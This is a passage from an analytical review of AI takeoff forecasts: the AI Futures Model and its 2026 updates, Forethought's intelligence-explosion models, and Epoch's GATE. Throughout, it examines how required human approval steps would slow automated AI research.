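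Newman still found the largest speedups hard to believe, though he accepted that his intuition might be wrong. He showed how a company might reach 2,500x, the figure in the *AI 2027* scenario itself. It would choose experiments ten times better, learn five times more from each, avoid bugs that had been ruining half of them, and use 1/25 as much computing power per experiment. These gains multiply because they all apply to the same experiments. He considers each gain remarkable on its own. If the saving in computing power were 5x instead of 25x, the total would be 500x.

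### When a rule reserves the step for people

Greenblatt's reply answers the objection that some tasks will be too hard for AI, because a superhuman AI researcher can do everything a person can. It does not seem to answer the objection that a human must do some steps, though this is an inference from the definitions and not a point made in the exchange. If a law requires a person to approve each large training run, an AI that can make the same decision 30 times as fast does not shorten the wait. None of the multipliers in the Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast includes a delay for such an approval.

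Such a delay could be much longer than the takeoff. If the 118 years of human research were divided into the 180-day cycles of the earlier example, each with a ten-day committee review, there would be about 240 reviews. They would take 6.5 years in total, while AI could do all the other work in less than ten months.

As in that example, the company could do more research between reviews. If each review covered 20 times as much progress but took no longer, the reviews would take about four months in total.

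## The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the *AI 2027* forecasts with a single model that runs from the present day to superintelligence. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) calculates the speedup at every moment from a company's coding labour, experiment compute and research taste, whereas the old takeoff forecast guessed a progress multiplier for each milestone.

With Lifland's median parameters, switching from the old timelines model to the AI Futures Model moved the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a smaller speedup in the period before AI can do all the coding. The old model had left out diminishing returns, so an AI that doubled the speed of software research would have permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency. A bug had also inflated the early speedups. Another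 year came from counting experiment compute, which the old model had ignored. The rest came from new parameter estimates and slower expected growth in chips and staff.

### One step of simulated time

The model measures AI capability by effective compute, E, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, S. At each step, E determines the share of coding that AI can do and the quality of its research taste. These determine how fast S grows, and a larger S raises E for the next step.

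Coding consists of many tasks. AI can do a task once E passes that task's threshold, and it gets more efficient at the task as E keeps rising. The labour on each task, G, is human labour plus AI labour, and the company divides both among the tasks to get the most coding done. In the example below, coding labour starts at 32 times its original amount, the number of chips stays fixed, and all quantities are relative to their starting values.

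| Step | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Combine the coding tasks | L = (average of G^−2)^(−1/2) | 32x the coding labour |
| Allow for losses from working in parallel | L^0.5 | Worth 5.7x in speed |
| Join with experiment compute, C | X = [α × (C^0.65)^−0.155 + (1 − α) × (L^0.5)^−0.155]^(−1/0.155) | 1.8x the experiments |
| Multiply by research taste, T | R = T × X | 3.6x the research effort, if taste has doubled |
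| Improve the software | Growth of S per unit of time = S^(1 − β) × R | |

An exponent ρ in these formulas corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 1/(1 − ρ). The −2 gives an elasticity of one third between tasks, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. The −0.155 gives an elasticity of 0.87 between compute and labour, within Davidson's preferred range. The weight α determines how much faster research would go with unlimited coding and the same chips. The modellers are very unsure of this speed-up, and their 90% interval runs from 2x to 201x. The example uses 20x, the geometric mean of those bounds, which makes α about 0.63.

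In the last row, β describes how quickly further improvements become harder to find. If β were 0.5, a company that had made its software four times as efficient would need twice as much research effort to keep improving it at the same percentage rate.

The model measures taste on a separate scale. It assumes that one human researcher in a thousand has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher, and it places AI on the same curve. Each time E grows by a given factor, AI taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations, up to a limit far above the human range. AI replaces the researchers whose taste it exceeds, starting with those with the least taste. The company's overall taste is an average, so it rises slowly at first and faster once AI has surpassed most of the staff.

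### What sets the speed of takeoff

More coding labour soon stops helping much because compute becomes the bottleneck. In the example, increasing coding labour from 32x to 1,000x would raise the number of experiments only from 1.8x to 2.9x. But research taste multiplies everything else in the model, so doubling it doubles research effort no matter how scarce chips are. This is a strong assumption, because a researcher with excellent taste still has to wait for experiments to finish.

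The AI Futures Model's forecast of the time from full coding automation to superintelligence is most sensitive to how quickly AI taste improves as E rises. It is also sensitive to the coding ceiling, the taste of the first AI that can do all the coding, the gap between median and top researchers, and how much a company would slow down with a tenth of its experiment compute.

Suppose each doubling of software efficiency multiplies taste by 2^m. The same doubling makes further progress 2^β times harder. If m is larger than β, taste alone can keep shortening the time that each doubling takes, which the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity. Let b be the time that one doubling of research speed takes, divided by the time the previous one took. With taste as the only thing improving, the equations give

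b = 2^(β/m − 1)

In the model's median case, b is 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last and taste alone cannot sustain an explosion. b is below 1 in 38% of simulations and below 0.7 in 17%. The *AI 2027* forecast implies a b of 0.7, which requires taste to improve about twice as fast as research gets harder.

Takeoff can continue even when b is above 1, because the company's stock of chips can also grow in the model. Lifland still thought the results were somewhat too slow. With his parameters, 43% of simulations went from full coding automation to superintelligence in under three years, and he raised this to 60% in his own forecast. The model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production, and a company with abundant AI labour could also switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

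### The 2026 changes

Takeoff begins with the Automated Coder, an AI that the leading company would dismiss all its human software engineers to keep. The original model estimated when it would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizons, which measure the length of coding tasks AI can complete by how long those tasks take people. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because time horizons were growing faster. Kokotajlo had also lowered the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do.

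That method's forecast depends on the shape of the time-horizon trend. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa found that one of the model's 33 parameters, which controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. By August the modellers shared this worry. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) instead gave most weight to coding uplift, which measures how much AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

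The simplest version of the new method has three inputs. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2x, assumed that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and put uplift at full coding automation at 20x. Uplift minus one must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. In the full model's median case, uplift at that milestone is 32x. Using that figure in the simple calculation would add less than four months, so this threshold matters much less than the time-horizon parameter did. The starting value of 2x is less certain. It is a compromise between a METR study that found 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR considers too low, and an Anthropic staff survey that gave 4x.

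After weighing the different methods and adding their own adjustments, the three forecasters gave these dates for the Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. If the curve levelled off at exactly 100%, AI would get ever closer to doing all the coding without reaching it. Lifland and his co-authors find it unrealistic that people would stay better than AI at some important coding tasks forever, so they let the curve level off above 100% and treat coding as fully automated where it crosses 100%. The default ceiling is 105%, which Kwa calls somewhat arbitrary. On a curve of the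 same steepness, lowering the ceiling to 101% makes the distance from half to full automation about 50% longer, measured in the logarithm of effective compute.

Kwa's own model has only eight parameters and never reaches full automation. Tasks combine in fixed proportions, so if AI does a share f of them, the same human labour gets 1/(1 − f) times as much done. This is Amdahl's law with infinitely fast AI. The median run still passes 99% automation in late 2032, and most runs reach 300 to 3,000 times the present research output by 2035, partly because chips and staff also grow. Research can therefore become very fast while humans still do some of the tasks, provided the human share keeps shrinking towards zero. Neither model has a rule that stops that share from shrinking.

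The August version also simulates the leading company's training run. Previously, better software raised the capability of the AI doing the research with no delay for training. In this version, the company has to train a model with the improvement before it can benefit. This extra serial step made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

Halstead suspects that the model omits other serial steps, since real AI research has many more stages than its equations represent. He therefore gives each simulated takeoff a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, counted from the Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The six months reflects his uncertainty about what the model lacks and is not an estimate of any particular bottleneck. The minimum has a modest effect. If half the simulated takeoffs would otherwise last less than six months, 37.5%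 still would. Halstead also shortens many of the slowest takeoffs, because AI might speed up chip production.

He also suggests that people might stay involved for longer if AI's reasoning and trustworthiness improve more slowly than its technical skill. If useful coding needs all three, the uplift trend could slow before it reaches full automation.

### Where a required human step would enter

In August the three forecasters also clarified that their dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, government intervention. This assumption excludes required human steps, because a company that makes a finished model wait for a committee is going more slowly than it could. In the forecasters' model, people still limit research while AI cannot do their tasks, but nothing requires people to keep doing a task once AI does it better. The dates are therefore not evidence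 that a required human step would make little difference.

A rule could reserve some coding work for people, such as reading every change to the training code. To represent this in the equations, the automation curve would have to level off below 1. With a task elasticity of one third, the ceiling on coding labour is m^(−1.5), where m is the human-only share. If m is 10%, the ceiling is about 32x, almost exactly the model's predicted uplift when full coding automation arrives. In the worked example, this would limit experiments to 1.8x while chips were fixed, whereas a million times the coding labour would bring 6x. Research taste would keep improving under such a rule.

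Kwa's model has a tighter limit of the same kind. If people still had to do 1% of the work, AI could multiply labour by at most 100. His parameters give labour an exponent between about 0.1 and 0.35, so a 100-fold increase in labour would multiply research output by between 1.6 and 5.

Reserving some decisions about experiments for people would have almost no effect in the AI Futures Model, because the model makes the doubtful assumption that overall taste is an ordinary average across decisions. Under that assumption, brilliant decisions by AI make up for poor ones by people, so leaving a tenth of the decisions to people would lower overall taste by at most a tenth, no matter how much better AI's taste became. If the decisions were complements with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, leaving the same tenth to people would limit overall taste to ten times the human level. The model does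 not represent complementarity between human and AI taste, so it can't be used to tell which assumption is more accurate.

An approval that takes a fixed number of days should enter the equations as a delay. If research continues during a review of d days, the company's coding and taste at time t depend on the effective compute of the model it had d days earlier. The 14-day wait at Anthropic, whose effect Lifland estimated, works this way.

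Suppose the first doubling of research speed takes 100 days, and a ten-day review follows each doubling. If all work stops during a review, software efficiency stays constant until the review ends.

| | b = 0.7, as in *AI 2027* | b = 1.2, the new median |
|---|---|---|
| Ten doublings without reviews | 324 days | 2,596 days |
| Ten doublings with reviews | 424 days | 2,696 days |
| Increase | 31% | 4% |
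| Last doubling without its review | 4 days | 516 days |
| Last doubling with its review | 14 days | 526 days |

With b at 0.7, any number of doublings would fit into 333 days without reviews, but the reviews limit research speed to at most one doubling every ten days. A required human step therefore slows the fastest simulated takeoffs the most. Halstead's six-month minimum adds no further delay once a takeoff has lasted six months, while the reviews continue to add delay.

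### The November 2026 update

Three months after the August forecasts, the team concluded that its model's forecasts had been too slow. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive of the three sets, the model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November 2026 below 4%.

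The update focuses on the superhuman AI researcher, an AI that can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. All the forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027 if there is no major deliberate slowdown in development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

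| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending recent progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how far its research tasks are automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| A toy model by Davidson, if software alone can sustain an explosion | During 2027 |
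| AI Futures Model, using only runs with a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of these methods use Anthropic's figures about itself or METR's assessment of Anthropic, so they are not independent. The last row has a further weakness because it comes from simulations that were very unlikely under the model, and the event that made them relevant suggests that something in the model is wrong. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speedup of 1.2x in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later, because the speedup was then growing more slowly than in most of the runs they had kept.

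The modellers published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They warn that the modelling may contain errors, but think these are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions. They could not settle on a reason why the model had failed. They also say that staff may overstate how much AI raises their own productivity.

The 1.7x already includes whatever time Anthropic was losing to approvals and other human steps in late 2026. Extending the trend in effect assumes that these steps will get faster along with everything else. If some of them, such as the ten-day committee review, stay the same length, a company that fits the trend well today could fall behind it later.

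Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that forecasters have since read too much into them. If Anthropic's experiment compute had grown to twice its usual trend, Redwood Research's formula would give 1.24x faster progress with no extra help from AI. He thinks growth above trend is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. AI would then still have caused some of the growth indirectly, but the company could keep up the pace only by continuing to add chips faster than before.

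He also doubts that the labour uplift is large enough to explain the acceleration without extra chips. He calculates that, because parallel work has diminishing returns, having 50 times as many researchers is worth only about as much as making each one seven times faster. If AI made them that much faster, Anthropic would therefore rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up frontier models. He suspects that Anthropic's researchers would not accept that trade.

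His objection to the white-collar forecast seems stronger. METR studied the automation of AI research, and people who expect superintelligence to take longer often accept that this could come soon. They doubt the next step, from research ability to general ability, because AI may need data from other fields that a laboratory cannot produce by itself. METR's evidence does not cover that step, and the AI Futures Project has called its own conversion between the two abilities very rough.

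Others accept part of the update. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the METR report strong evidence that full automation will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating even if computing power is held fixed.

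*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a variant of the November model that separates two kinds of taste: judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold at full scale, and judging whether a better score makes an AI model more useful in practice. The second is hard to train because the feedback is slow and easy to game. If it improves by half a standard deviation for each year's worth of progress at the 2025 pace, AI that matches top experts at virtually everything arrives in February 2029. If it improves by three standard deviations, the rate used for the first kind, that date moves 20 months earlier, to June 2027. Both rates are assumptions.

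The variant also divides researchers' time between implementing ideas, judging experiments and overseeing AI agents. For a world that deliberately slows development, ronbodkin proposes requiring people to understand the research and be accountable for it. That would add a required human step, leaving the same people less time for the rest of the research.

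## Forethought's models of research after full automation

The AI Futures Model covers the period in which AI takes over a company's research task by task. Forethought's models start once AI has taken over all of it. Forethought uses them to examine whether progress then keeps speeding up or fades while the stock of chips stays fixed. Because these models include no people, they cannot show how much a required human step would slow progress.

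### The returns parameter

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) explains its question with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. The next doubling needs more papers, because the easiest ideas have already been found.

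| | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers at work | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Papers needed, if each doubling takes 3 times as many | 2 | 6 | 18 | 54 |
| Months this takes | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| Papers needed, if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| Months this takes | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the first, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce, so progress slows. In the second, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and any number of doublings would fit into eight months if nothing else limited progress. The boundary between the two cases is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

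The returns parameter, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the research ever done in the field, doubles once. Each doubling of efficiency then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, and twice as many researchers share it, so

Time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1, every doubling takes equally long. The two cases in the table correspond to r of about 0.63 and 1.7.

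Software progress that slows over time can still be fast at first. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in the first year. Eth and Davidson put this in the same range as today's progress when hardware growth is included. If r is instead 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

### Eth and Davidson's estimates

Nobody can yet measure r for AI researchers, so Eth and Davidson estimate it from data on human researchers. They compare how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew, relying mostly on Epoch AI's work.

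| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision, training efficiency | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, data efficiency | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Forethought considers the computer vision estimate the most relevant of Epoch AI's, although it ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. Another, very rough estimate of 4 comes from dividing a 28% yearly improvement in algorithms by 7% yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

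These estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better tools and prompts. They also count a new ability only if it improves measured efficiency. Eth and Davidson think each omission could make the estimates too low by up to about a factor of two, and they guess that r is currently between 1 and 4.

Eth and Davidson then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made all this progress while their computing power was growing quickly. Each new scale of hardware made possible easy discoveries that nobody could have looked for before, and a fixed stock of chips would not open up any more of them. They chose the size of the cut by judgement. Using the lower range, they give a 30–60% chance that software alone would sustain an explosion. They put this figure in a footnote because they did not want readers to fixate on it.

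The other obstacle Forethought considers is retraining, since many ideas help only after the company has trained a new model with them. Forethought expects this to delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it, because the company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If the first run takes two months and each later run is 10% shorter than the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. If each is 25% shorter, they fit into eight months.

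Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that retraining makes software progress take about 20% longer to accelerate. In Davidson's median case, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining it has to double six times, because one doubling goes into halving the length of training runs. This estimate assumes that training runs have been getting shorter all along. If they still take 100 days when full automation arrives, Davidson's simulated explosions last about three times as long, for example 16 months instead of five. He thinks an explosion in under ten months is then unlikely, unless improvements that need no retraining bring large gains.

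### Davidson and Houlden's inputs

Davidson and Houlden turned this reasoning into a forecast in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They ran their model many times, drawing four inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup of software progress | 2x | 8x | 32x |
| Returns parameter r at full automation | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
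| Distance to the ceiling on software, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Gain from parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A shortage of compute first affects the initial speedup. Davidson and Houlden suppose that 30 AI copies replace each researcher and think 30 times as fast, the same 900-fold increase in labour that Forethought put to its five interviewees. Their formula gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Thinking 30 times as fast therefore speeds up research by 30^0.5, or 5.5x. Having 30 times as many workers adds a factor of only 30^0.3, or 2.8x, because they duplicate some of one another's work. The combined speedup is 15x. Two estimates from the interviews were 10x and 28x. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8x to be cautious, partly because earlier AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

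In Forethought's note on compute, Davidson's preferred range for the elasticity goes up to 1, at which the speed of research has no ceiling. At 0.71, the ceiling would be 5.7x, which is below their median starting value.

The median for r comes from a chain of adjustments to the computer vision estimate:

| Step | r after it |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Double it, because efficient training also makes each AI researcher more capable | 2.8 |
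| Raise it for improvements made after training | 4 |
| Lower it because compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Lower it because researchers get no new scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Lower it because good ideas will be scarcer by 2030 | 1.2 |

The result is so close to 1 that almost any of these steps could determine whether progress accelerates. Without the first doubling, r would end at 0.6. That doubling is based on small machine-learning experiments, which suggested a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. Davidson and Houlden also estimate r from gains in running efficiency, without counting better abilities, and get 1 to 2. They see this as support for r above 1, but they did not apply the three downward steps, which would reduce the estimate to 0.3 to 0.6.

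The fourth input, p, is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when parallel labour doubles. With p included, each doubling takes 2^(p × (1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. If r is 3, that is 87% as long with p at 0.3, compared with 63% with p at 1. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but p has a large effect on how sharply it does.

Davidson and Houlden estimate the ceiling by starting from the human brain, which performs perhaps 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. They assume that training the first AI able to do all AI research takes about 10^28 operations, so matching the brain's efficiency would be a 10,000-fold improvement. Allowing for uncertainty, they put this gap at two to six factors of ten. They add another four to ten factors of ten for ways to learn better than people do, such as clearer teaching material, more material than anyone could read in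 a lifetime, and learning rules that biology cannot implement. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they count each factor of ten as a year of progress.

In the model, r falls steadily as software approaches this ceiling and reaches zero there. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance. So in the median case, progress stops accelerating after less than two years' worth of gains, though it stays fast for some time. Davidson and Houlden say their assumption could easily be very wrong in either direction. Returns might hold up until software is close to the ceiling, or collapse much earlier.

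### Three years of progress in one

The forecast measures progress in years at the recent overall pace. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that pace to software and half to growing compute, so with compute fixed, software has to improve six times as fast as before to deliver three years of progress in one year. For simple comparison, the last column below assumes that every run keeps its initial speedup throughout.

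| Progress at the recent pace | Time it takes | Davidson and Houlden's result | Initial speedup only |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year or less | 57% | 60% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months or less | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year or less | 18% | 17% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months or less | 12% | 0% |

Davidson and Houlden round their one-year results to 60% and 20%. The initial speedup alone gives nearly the same figures, because over a year the runs that speed up roughly offset those that slow down. This is partly a coincidence of the chosen ranges. Over four months the feedback loop matters much more, and without it no run could reach ten years of progress.

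Davidson and Houlden also run a variant of the model that starts with today's AI and lets the speedup build up over five years. To match the earlier start, they raise the median r to 1.7 and move the ceiling three years further away. The chance of three years of progress in one year rises only from 56% to 59%, while the chance of ten years in one rises from 17% to 32%. The more modest outcome therefore depends mainly on the size of the initial speedup, and the extreme one on r and the ceiling.

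Adding retraining to the model changes the one-year figures by at most two percentage points. Progress accelerates more slowly, but it also fades more slowly, because a company whose progress is slowing has time for longer training runs.

Davidson and Houlden also conclude that progress will not be 30 times as fast over a year unless AI research finds a radically new approach. This follows from their ceiling, which never allows more than 16 years' worth of progress. By a rough calculation, they estimate about a 20% chance that an explosion would be faster than the median forecast published with *AI 2027*.

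### Criticisms of the evidence for r

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill made their own estimates of r and found problems with all of them. Counting papers on language models misses ideas from other fields. The Transformer, for example, uses residual connections, which came largely from computer vision. Counting only the staff and chips of AI companies leaves out academic research. If academic effort grew more slowly than the companies' effort, including it would raise r.

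Their central estimates of r, based on counts of papers, run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% ranges extend below 1 for computer vision and reinforcement learning, while the range for language models is about 1.1 to 3.2. Their estimate for OpenAI is lower. With compute weighted at two thirds and staff at one third, the company's research inputs grew slightly faster than training efficiency did, which puts r at about 0.96 even while compute was growing.

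Their two-thirds cut to r for fixed compute is also larger than Davidson and Houlden's two compute adjustments, which together cut r by 58%. Replacing those adjustments with the two-thirds cut in the chain above would lower the median r from 1.2 to about 0.95. Ho and Whitfill also point out that if research cannot keep growing without more compute, as with an elasticity below 1, the feedback loop fails whatever the value of r.

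*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose authors include Eth and Davidson, uses the average of the paper-based estimates to calculate how fast progress could accelerate. The calculation starts from today's pace, at which training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, and includes no initial jump from automation. Each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast. The calculation ignores compute and data limits. In it, doubling research effort also more than doubles the pace of progress, which is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating one another's work. With the same r of about 1.4 but Davidson and Houlden's p of 0.3, the tenfold speedup would take about six years. In Davidson and Houlden's own model, though, the initial jump from automation would provide most of that speedup at once.

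A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* objected that the paper does too little to stress how crude its estimates are. Davidson and Houlden do call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers, but the commenter worried that 40 pages of economic modelling and simulation make a guess look firmer than it is. The objection seems fair for the ten-year figure, which depends heavily on a ceiling that nobody knows how to measure.

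### The time each loop takes

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, criticises the equations themselves for treating improvement as continuous, so that every gain immediately helps to produce the next one. In practice, AI has to find an improvement, build it into a model and put that model to work before the next loop begins. Ord calls the length of a loop the generation time. If it can never fall below some minimum, only a limited number of loops fit before any given date. Each loop adds a finite amount, so capabilities are still finite on that date, whereas in the simplest equations they become infinite in finite time when r is above 1.

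Ord thinks it plausible that progress would speed up while loops were getting shorter, settle at a high but steady growth rate once they could get no shorter, and finally level off. He accepts that nobody in the debate expects infinite growth, which Davidson and Houlden's ceiling already rules out. The objection matters more for their fastest runs, because the model has no minimum time for a loop, even in the variant with retraining. Software doubles every 11 days at the median initial speedup, and in less than three days at 32x.

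Human approval in every loop would set such a minimum. Davidson and Houlden exclude pauses for people to understand new developments, check safety or assess legal risk. Eth and Davidson likewise analyse what happens if nobody deliberately slows progress. But they suggest that companies should not exceed some threshold, such as five times the recent pace of software progress, without precautions that include outside approval of high-stakes decisions. The median initial speedup of 8x would exceed a fivefold threshold.

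If all work stopped for a ten-day review after every doubling of software, the 8x would fall to about 4.3x from the start. A ten-day review after every 180 days of work would reduce it only to about 7.6x.

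## Epoch's GATE and other models of partial automation

Other models of automation, unlike Forethought's, keep people working on some tasks, either until AI learns to do them or throughout the simulation. An early example is *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, a 2023 report by Tom Davidson for the funder Open Philanthropy. In Davidson's model, AI can do a larger share of tasks as developers train it with more effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better software.

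Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) applies this idea to the whole economy. It also uses Davidson's "FLOP gap", the number of factors of ten in effective compute between the point where AI begins to affect the world economy significantly and the point where it can do every task.

### How automation spreads in GATE

GATE simulates a planner who divides the economy's output between consumption and investment. The planner can invest in chips, in hardware and software research, and in ordinary capital such as factories. More investment in AI leads to more automation, which raises output and leaves more to invest.

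The automated share of tasks stays at its starting level until effective compute reaches the lower end of the FLOP gap. After that, each tenfold increase in effective compute raises the share by the same number of percentage points, up to 100%. For example, if AI can do 10% of tasks at the start and the gap spans three factors of ten, each tenfold increase raises the share by 30 percentage points.

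How much this raises output depends on the task elasticity. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that GATE sets it at 0.61, with a range from 0.17 to 0.83, while Davidson's 2023 model used 0.67. The table uses the ceiling formula for human-only tasks to show the maximum output of people with unlimited AI labour in this example, compared with people alone.

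| Effective compute, as a share of what full automation needs | Human-only tasks | Ceiling at σ = 0.17 | Ceiling at σ = 0.61 | Ceiling at σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 90% | 1.1x | 1.3x | 1.9x |
| 1/100 | 60% | 1.9x | 3.7x | 20x |
| 1/10 | 30% | 4.3x | 22x | 1,200x |
| 1/2 | 9% | 18x | 480x | 1.4 million x |
| All of it | 0% | No limit | No limit | No limit |

GATE's simulations would give smaller gains than the table shows, because AI labour is limited and output also needs capital. But the table shows that, in a model like this one, a high elasticity allows large gains while people still do many of the tasks, whereas a low one delays most of the gains until the last tenfold increase in effective compute. In every case the human bottleneck disappears at full automation.

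It disappears because GATE assumes that the last tasks are no harder to automate than the first, measured in factors of ten. GATE's documentation describes its list of tasks as simple and static, and notes that new tasks could appear as automation proceeds. Users can also replace the straight line with another curve, such as one that levels off below 100% to represent tasks that people always do.

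An existing AI model can also take over a task before a larger one is trained, if it runs for longer on that task. In one of GATE's examples, using a hundred times more computing power to run a model has the same effect as using ten times more to train it. In the example above, that would let AI do another 30% of tasks, though using it for them would be expensive.

### How research enters the model

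None of this applies to research itself, because GATE does not divide research into tasks. The equation for software efficiency, S, uses only money:

Growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ × Λ

Here, I is spending on software research, and θ sets the overall speed. The exponent φ describes how quickly improvements get harder to find, and λ describes how much extra spending helps. The last factor, Λ, falls from 1 to 0 as software approaches its physical limits.

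The equation has no separate terms for human researchers and AI labour. GATE's documentation suggests lowering λ to represent human bottlenecks. With λ at 0.3, for example, ten times the spending makes research twice as fast, and a hundred times makes it four times as fast. This penalty is steep, but more spending always speeds up research further, whereas Amdahl's law sets a limit that no amount of spending could overcome.

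*GATE* also leaves out the difference between serial and parallel work, and treats training as continuous. The model includes no delays for training runs to finish or for committees to approve them. We can therefore learn little from its results about required human steps in AI research.

### Epoch's doubts about research-led growth

Some of Epoch's researchers doubt that automated research will be the main way AI speeds up growth. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* estimates that formal research accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, while investment in equipment and buildings accounts for about half. Output also responds about five times as strongly to labour as to research, so automating ordinary jobs should be worth more than automating research.

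AI research could still be an exception, because better AI can improve the next AI. Epoch's earlier estimates would make a software explosion about as likely as not if it needed only research effort. But researchers also learn from experiments. Among the software fields Epoch has studied, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each about 3x to 4x a year. This suggests that experiments matter, although Epoch acknowledges that it cannot show how far extra thinking could replace them.

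Epoch also points out that software libraries and coding tools have automated much of the programming in research without causing an explosion, as one would expect if research tasks were complements. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed weakens this argument as applied to AI research, though extra chips may explain some of the increase. Epoch concluded that a software-only explosion should be treated as unlikely unless better evidence appears.

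It also argues that research jobs require too many different abilities for AI to automate them before most other work. Epoch judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of 14 tasks that an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists. The example applies poorly to AI research, which doesn't involve preparing tissue samples or handling toxic materials.

In a newer Epoch piece, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) objects, as Ho and Whitfill did, to growth models that put no limit on parallel work. GATE's research equation has no such limit either. The objection applies even after AI has automated all research. No number of extra engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to design, build and test changes, and each round depends on the last.

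Research in Trammell's model is therefore limited by whichever is scarcer: research labour and equipment, or the technology for dividing and coordinating the work, such as software that lets many AI agents work as a team. If this technology improves as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the need for it doesn't change the outcome. If it improves more slowly, an explosion takes longer, and if it improves slowly enough, growth becomes faster but does not keep accelerating.

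Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce an explosion. He proposes giving progressively larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and a fixed amount of time, to find out when adding agents stops helping. Such a test could also include a human approval step between rounds, which extra agents would not shorten.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

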